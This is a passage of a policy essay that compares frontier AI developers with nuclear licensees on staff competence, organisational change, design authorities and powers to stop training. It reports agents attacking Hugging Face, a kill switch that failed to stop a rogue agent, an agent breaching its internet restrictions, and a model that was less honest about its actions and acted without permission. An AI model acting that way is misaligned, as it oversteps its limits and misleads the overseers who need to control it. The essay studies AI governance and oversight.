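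Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) is closer to a frontier developer's situation, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. They reported using Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, and some worried that they were losing the skills needed to check its output. Others felt they were learning faster because Claude helped them work in unfamiliar areas. Anthropic did not test their skills, and the survey dates from August 2025, when staff delegated much less than they do now.

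Other results are more encouraging. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found that Harvard physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a good class. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from a teaching system than from an ordinary AI assistant, though the sample was small and the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.10 to 1.05. Everyone in that study had AI help, so it cannot show whether they would have learned more without it. It does suggest that a developer could lose less skill by setting up its agents to teach as well as to finish the job.

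None of these studies followed engineers who had supervised agents for a year and then had to work alone, so skill loss at a frontier developer, though likely, is unproven. A developer that repeated the two-week exercise every year would soon have better evidence than anyone has now.

Some nuclear licensees' competence rules would already require engineers to do some work without AI. According to the Safety Directors Forum, these licensees accept evidence of a person's competence only if that person alone produced the work, usually within the past three to six months. An engineer who had done all her work through AI agents for more than six months would usually have nothing to submit. Working without AI for half a day a week would give her that evidence and might also keep her skills from fading.

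### Automation as an organisational change

Moving work from staff to agents would almost certainly count as an organisational change under licence condition 36. ONR does not normally require an assessment when one competent person replaces another in the same job, unless the replacement is a contractor. Replacing an engineer with an AI system seems to need at least as much thought. The Safety Directors Forum also lists new IT systems and ways of working among possible triggers, if they change people's roles or the competence they need.

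The forum gives the fatal fire and explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia as an example of what can go wrong. Esso had moved key expertise away from the plant without properly considering the consequences.

ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) describes how a licensee should grade each change by the harm that poor planning or execution could cause. For a frontier developer, the four categories might look like this.

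| Category | Harm if the change goes wrong | Possible example with agents | What a licensee must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, on and off the site | Agents take over the design of rewards and safety training | Get ONR's agreement |
| 2 | Significant, across much of the site | Agents take over a whole department's testing | Give ONR at least 20 working days' notice, and wait if it wants to review the change |
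| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | Agents troubleshoot one team's failed experiments | Enter it in a register that ONR can inspect |
| 4 | Little or none | Agents format charts | Enter it in the register |

The licensee may not count its planned safeguards when it chooses a change's category. A developer therefore couldn't put the transfer of safety training into Category 3 on the grounds that another model would monitor the agents. The monitoring belongs in the plan for making the change safe. ONR also wants somebody independent to challenge the category before the change goes ahead.

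A Category 1 or 2 change needs a detailed risk assessment and an implementation plan. The board or senior executives should follow its progress, and the licensee should later review whether the change achieved its aims. *LC 36*, ONR's guide for inspectors on the condition, tells them to find out whether the licensee would be willing to delay its programme if it had problems with organisational capability. It would be revealing to ask the same question of an AI company that is racing its competitors.

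ONR also warns against "salami slicing", which means dividing a major change into small ones that look harmless. With agents, this can happen unintentionally. One engineer lets an agent run her tests, a colleague lets it fix the failures, and a few months later the agent is designing the experiments. No single step seems to need an assessment, so the register of changes may be empty even though the team's work has changed substantially.

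A developer would need a trigger for assessment that doesn't depend on somebody noticing the change. For example, it could measure every quarter the share of each safety-related task that agents lead, and require an assessment whenever that share passes 25 per cent. The assessment should cover everything since the last one. At the pace Anthropic reported for 2026, this would have produced a lot of paperwork, as would any other change of that size.

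### Cutting a team from twelve to four

Suppose a developer has 12 people working on rewards and safety data. Agents now write most of the changes, so the department head proposes keeping four people to specify the work and accept the results.

The assessment would start from the team's current baseline of two experts in each of six areas, such as graders or data filters. On a team of four, each person would have to know three areas well to maintain that coverage.

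A team of four can also be too small for the workload. If leave, sickness and training reduce a 40-hour week to 30 hours, four people provide 120 hours. Suppose that each week the team must rule on 20 important changes at three hours each, and spend 25 hours on specifications and tests, 20 on complaints and alerts, and 15 on repeating past results. Those tasks take all 120 hours. Half a day of unaided work for each person adds another 16, so the team is 16 hours short even in a week when nothing goes wrong.

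Five people would have 150 hours for 140 hours of work. But if one fell ill for two months, the remaining four would again be short, with only 120 hours. Six people could manage with one missing. A draft assessment might therefore read as follows.

| Part of the assessment | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Cut the cost of changes to rewards and safety data, and make them faster |
| Category | 1, because most of a safety function moves to agents and a bad change could reach the public in a released model |
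| Main risks | Hurried approvals, areas that only one person understands, and loss of what the departing staff know |
| Decision asked of the board | Reject a team of four. Approve eight now, and six after three months if the team meets the conditions |
| Conditions for each cut | Departing staff have recorded what they know, and two remaining people can explain recent changes in each area. The smaller team has passed the two-week exercise |
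| Warning signs | More than 45 hours' work a week, a growing backlog of checks, or more approvals without comment |
| Way back | Departing staff move to other teams and stay available for six months after the last cut |
| Review | Six months after the last cut, by people outside the department, who report to the board |

Borderline cases between Categories 1 and 2 go in the higher category, as ONR expects. No regulator would have to agree to the developer's plan, so an outside reviewer would have to challenge it instead.

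The plan also depends on consulting the staff it affects. ONR considers an adequate assessment unlikely in many cases without them, because they often have unique knowledge of how they do their work. They might know, for instance, that an "approval" often involves a long conversation with another team. But staff are less likely to describe their work candidly if they expect to lose their jobs. Moving them to other teams instead of dismissing them makes honest answers more likely, and lets the developer reverse the change if it goes badly.

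ONR's *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations* accepts that such organisations can hardly avoid having some jobs that only one person can do, or people who hold several roles, but it expects them to plan for those people's absence. The allowance is for organisations with a lower nuclear hazard, typically with fewer than 50 people in safety roles. The department head might cite these small operators as evidence that very few people are enough, but a frontier developer can afford more staff, and its models may not be a lower hazard.

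### Why short-lived models still need a memory

Since models last months and reactors last decades, it could seem wasteful to preserve the reasons behind a model that will soon be gone.

Some of the knowledge becomes outdated with each new model. A penalty of 0.05 may suit one model and be far too strong for the next, and one model's test scores are a poor guide to another's. But the next model usually inherits the reward code, the graders, the data filters and much of the training data, some of it written by earlier models. It can also inherit any faults in these, as OpenAI found with its goblins.

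The reason for a setting often remains useful after the setting is out of date. Future staff will need to know that a large penalty made the model guess instead of asking, even though they won't need to know that 0.05 was the best penalty in 2026. They also need to know when a reason has stopped applying. If the customer who wanted confirmation before every deletion has left, somebody should decide whether the exception in the reward code still serves a purpose. Otherwise it will stay there for years because everyone is afraid to change it.

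The short service lives of AI models also mean more handovers. A power station whose staff turn over every ten years would go through four handovers in 40 years, while a developer that replaces its coding model every four months would go through four in 16 months.

The objection is right about the cost, and a developer needn't keep every detail of every model for decades. When it retires a model, staff could go through the design records and mark what the successor still uses. ONR suggests that "hold points" may be useful before a new phase in projects with changing needs, to confirm that people with the right skills are in place. The start of each major training run would be a good time for one, because mistakes are still easy to correct then.

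The developer could discard the remaining records once nobody uses the old model and no newer model has learned from its output. The second condition may take much longer to meet, because text that one model wrote can stay in the training data for many generations of models.

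## Who can reject a change or stop the work

A hold point before a training run is useful only if somebody can refuse to let the run start. Staff who know about a problem may lack that power. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives they were worried about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The two employees were right about the monitoring, but ONR would not have called them a design authority, because nobody had to act on their warning.

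### ONR's tests of authority

ONR's guidance on design authorities contains five tests of their power:

- independence from the people who run the plant
- a line to the board
- power to approve or reject design changes
- formal authority to recommend that operations change or stop, with a process for settling disagreements
- no way for designers and operators to bypass it

The fourth test is weaker than it sounds, because ONR's design authority can forbid a change, such as a new cooling pump, but can only recommend shutting down the reactor.

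At a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent of operations is the research organisation that trains the models, because it has a schedule to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published who handles safety decisions, but none of these arrangements clearly passes the test of independence. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer approves important training and deployment decisions. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. He surely understands the models, but an inspector would want to know who decides when Kaplan himself wants a change.

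OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own leaders. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, in 2025. Rotation brings in fresh views, but a year is a short time to learn a training pipeline well enough to overrule the people who work on it. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, councils approve the company's plan once a model nears a dangerous capability. The framework does not specify how independent the councils are of the teams that build the models.

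OpenAI has the strongest arrangements for involving its board. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the board's Safety and Security Committee can order safety measures, including halting a release. Anthropic's officer must tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Google DeepMind's framework describes no reporting line from its councils to the board of Alphabet, the parent company.

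The third test is harder for OpenAI to meet because, under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. Anthropic's officer can give or withhold approval. But all these powers concern whole models and the thresholds they might cross. None of the three companies' frameworks gives anyone authority to approve or reject changes to the training pipeline, such as a new penalty for asking questions, although most of the design work happens there.

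The companies have published more about when to stop work than about who can stop it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, allows a model with acceptable risks to "be approved for continued development and internal use" but does not name who approves it.

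The clearest power to stop work is more recent and belongs to people much lower in the organization. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because the work stops when the teams are unsure. In June, the on-call staff had let the suspicious ExploitGym run continue.

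A stop control also has to work. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned and argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear engineers and aviation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited incidents including a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

None of the three frameworks contains a rule against bypassing the people with safety powers. Nuclear companies write such powers into their procedures. Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, gives its technical authority the power to approve or reject technical solutions and a reporting line to the managing director that is independent of operations (Sellafield Ltd, 2016). A frontier developer could write similar powers into its own procedures in an afternoon. It could also enforce them better than a power station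 can, by setting software permissions so that no agent or researcher can merge a change to the reward code without the authority's approval.

### Who made the decisions of 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back work at least four times in 2026. By July, for example, it had suspended its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks, because the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. In August, after the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In September it paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet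 restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

OpenAI explained its reasons for the August pause in some detail, but it did not name the person or committee that decided. The reasons show that OpenAI knew by then about the gaps in its monitoring and isolation, so the people who decided relied on specific facts about the company's safeguards, even if they got them late.

The fourth case was a rejected model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI scrapped the release but hopes to train later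 models from the same base.

This looks like a design authority at work, because people who knew the previous model compared the new one with it, and the company rejected the new one. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The public accounts don't show whether Jain's team rejected a model that Altman wanted to release or Altman dropped a disappointing product on her team's advice. The first would mean that OpenAI's safety function has real power. The second would mean that the decision depended on Altman's good judgment, and his successor might decide differently. An inspector could ask for the record of the decision, and then for any case in which the safety function refused something the chief executive wanted.

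Day-to-day authority is also unclear. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many routine security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Stuckey's post is the kind of standing function ONR looks for, but Brockman, as president, also has to consider release dates.

Anthropic disclosed in a post at the end of August 2026 that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer. In February, it had weakened the pledge in its safety policy to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. OpenAI has made the same argument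 and wants developers to agree on shared limits instead, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post.

When the decision to stop work depends partly on how far behind competitors are, it shifts towards the chief executive. An engineer who knows the pipeline can judge whether the safeguards are adequate, but she has no special knowledge of competitors' progress. ONR asks whether a licensee would delay its programme, and it makes no exception for a licensee whose rivals are building faster.

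A design authority also needs staff to bring it bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the board, its safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports their warning that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anybody for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but an inspector could ask the remaining safety staff in private whether they now hesitate to report problems.

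### A thousand changes a day

A design authority can reject only the changes it hears about, even if it has every power on ONR's list. ONR accepts that the design authority need not study every change, and expects the licensee to have a process for deciding how closely it should be involved. At a power station, people grade each proposal by its importance to safety, and there are few enough proposals for this to work.

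Suppose a frontier developer merges 1,000 changes to its pipeline each working day. Agents grade them and send the most significant 1 per cent to the design authority. If each takes three hours to review, these ten changes a day require 150 hours of work a week, which is a full load for five people.

Suppose also that the agents wrongly grade 0.5 per cent of the other 990 as minor. About five significant changes a day then go through without the design authority seeing them, or about 100 in four weeks. If all ten of the changes it does see are significant, it misses a third of the significant changes. These rates are invented, but whenever nearly all changes are minor, a small error rate among them can let through almost as many significant changes as the authority reviews.

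Under an ONR rule for a similar situation, a licensee may let its main contractor deal with departures from a drawing that do not affect the technical specification, provided that the design authority is told about every one and can overturn the contractor's decision. A design authority that received 990 notifications a day would probably stop reading them.

Random regrading is the remedy that takes the least effort. If people regrade 50 of the 990 changes each day, at five minutes each, the work takes a little over four hours a day. They would find a misgraded change about once every four days, and nearly all the other misgraded changes would still get through. Regrading is better for measuring how often changes are misgraded. After four weeks, people would have regraded 1,000 changes and found about five errors, which would put the true error rate between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent. People, or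 at least a different kind of system, should do the regrading, not a second copy of the grading model.

Regrading works much better if staff know which changes to check. Suppose a tenth of the changes touch rewards, safety data or agents' permissions, and this tenth includes four of the five misgraded changes. People could regrade all 99 changes in that group in about eight hours a day, leaving one significant change unseen instead of five. But somebody has to know the pipeline well enough to say which parts matter, and to notice when an apparently harmless part starts to affect the rewards.

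A developer could also limit the rate of change. Four people each grading for six hours a day could get through 288 changes, so if people had to grade everything, the agents would have to slow to less than a third of their pace. Few developers would accept that for the whole pipeline, though it might be reasonable for the reward code alone. The limit would have to account for the size of each change, because otherwise agents, or the engineers directing them, would soon learn to combine ten changes into one.

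In a frozen period, nobody merges anything for, say, a week before a major training run, and staff test the pipeline. This gives them a fixed version to examine, which they otherwise never have. But if the agents keep working during the freeze, 5,000 changes will be waiting when it ends. The developer should then merge them gradually, or the freeze will only have delayed the problem by a week.

Approval before each major run is probably the most useful of these remedies, because there are far fewer runs than changes. The design authority would compare the pipeline version about to train a model with the last version it approved. If a run starts every four weeks, some 20,000 changes separate the two, but many of them will have overwritten each other. Staff can check how the data, rewards and settings now differ, and test the combined effect. They would also have a second chance to catch some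 of the 100 significant changes that the agents graded as minor. The approval should lapse if anyone changes the rewards during the run.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed something close to this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI models can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

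*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment. OpenAI wants the argument made earlier than usual because a model can do harm during training, as the company discovered in July.

卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes how the review would work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research area or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's safety committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case, a plan for pausing all affected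 runs takes effect. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Much of this fits ONR's approach. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case, and their performance reviews take it into account. ONR expects the people who operate a plant to own its safety case. The dissent report partly answers Nancy Leveson's objection that safety cases encourage bias. Individual vetoes also give the head of safety more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations.

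The vetoes may be less independent than they appear. Two of the three leaders run research, so the head of safety is the only one whose main job is not to get models trained. Giving the other two a veto does no harm, because a veto can stop a run but not force one through. But if the head of safety is away or gives in under pressure, the only vetoes left belong to the people who want the run. In his commentary on the proposal, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power is not held at one level of management. It would also help to know whether the chief executive can overrule a veto.

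The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. They concentrate on how the model behaves, how well the company contains it and what the monitors can detect. They do not seem to set any standard for what the people who write or approve the safety case must know. Three leaders could each read a well-written safety case, much of it perhaps drafted by agents, and approve it without being able to explain a single reward.

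By November OpenAI had adopted some of this practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model has to pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also says that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. ONR would not accept "may" in a description of the design authority's role. If the group's review is optional, people in a hurry can skip it.

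### What laws and accords ask about competence

Licence conditions 12 and 36 require a nuclear licensee to use competent people and to have enough of them, while the rules for frontier AI mostly cover what a company must publish and report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to ONR's approach, with commitments about decisions and resources as well as disclosure. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the organisation, and to give the people responsible enough staff, information and computing power. They also promise to continue developing a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and to use suitably expert teams to evaluate it. However, a company could keep all these promises without employing anyone who knew why its training pipeline was designed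 as it was.

OpenAI's response shows how much the code leaves open. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the code, and the subsidiary's board oversees serious risks "for EU purposes". ONR would ask whether that board is the controlling mind. The framework does not specify whether the Irish directors could stop a training run if they thought the risk unacceptable but the American company wanted to continue.

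California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the company chooses those practices. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. This could have helped the two who sent the emails, but it would not have given them the power to delay a test. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's model in most respects. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do. Such rules could, but need not, include a standard of competence for the developer's staff.

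Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The committee would bring the companies closer to meeting ONR's test of a line to the board, but it would still need to hear from someone inside each company who understands the pipeline and is free to speak.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. It would be a natural place to define what a developer's own people should know.

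### Whether outsiders can supply the missing knowledge

A developer whose staff no longer understand its pipeline might turn to outside experts. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let them assess its models from inside the company. The assessors can get access to source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and the researchers who made them, depending on what each assessment needs.

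For its part, Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether training gave models any incentive to undermine their developer, whether hard tests can make them try, whether any have tried during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreement's limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In thezvi's view, the assessors are well chosen, but the arrangement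 falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

These assessors know a great deal about AI models and may well find problems that OpenAI's staff have missed, but they cannot be OpenAI's design authority. Under ONR's standard, they would count towards OpenAI's own capability only if they became embedded contractors, but assessors are valuable because the company does not direct their conclusions. If they started approving changes to the pipeline, somebody else would have to assess those decisions.

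The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But a government team would have the same difficulty as private assessors. ONR employs specialists who can examine a safety case in detail, but it still expects the licensee to make the case and understand it.

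Outside assessors could do more for a developer's competence by testing it. They could draw the random sample of changes, question the staff who approved them and check whether the design authority had seen the significant ones. They could also ask to see the last run that anyone vetoed. Apollo's pilot does not cover this, because its four questions are about the models. When Apollo's six people leave, they will take most of what they have learned about how OpenAI builds its models, and OpenAI will still need staff of its own with that knowledge.
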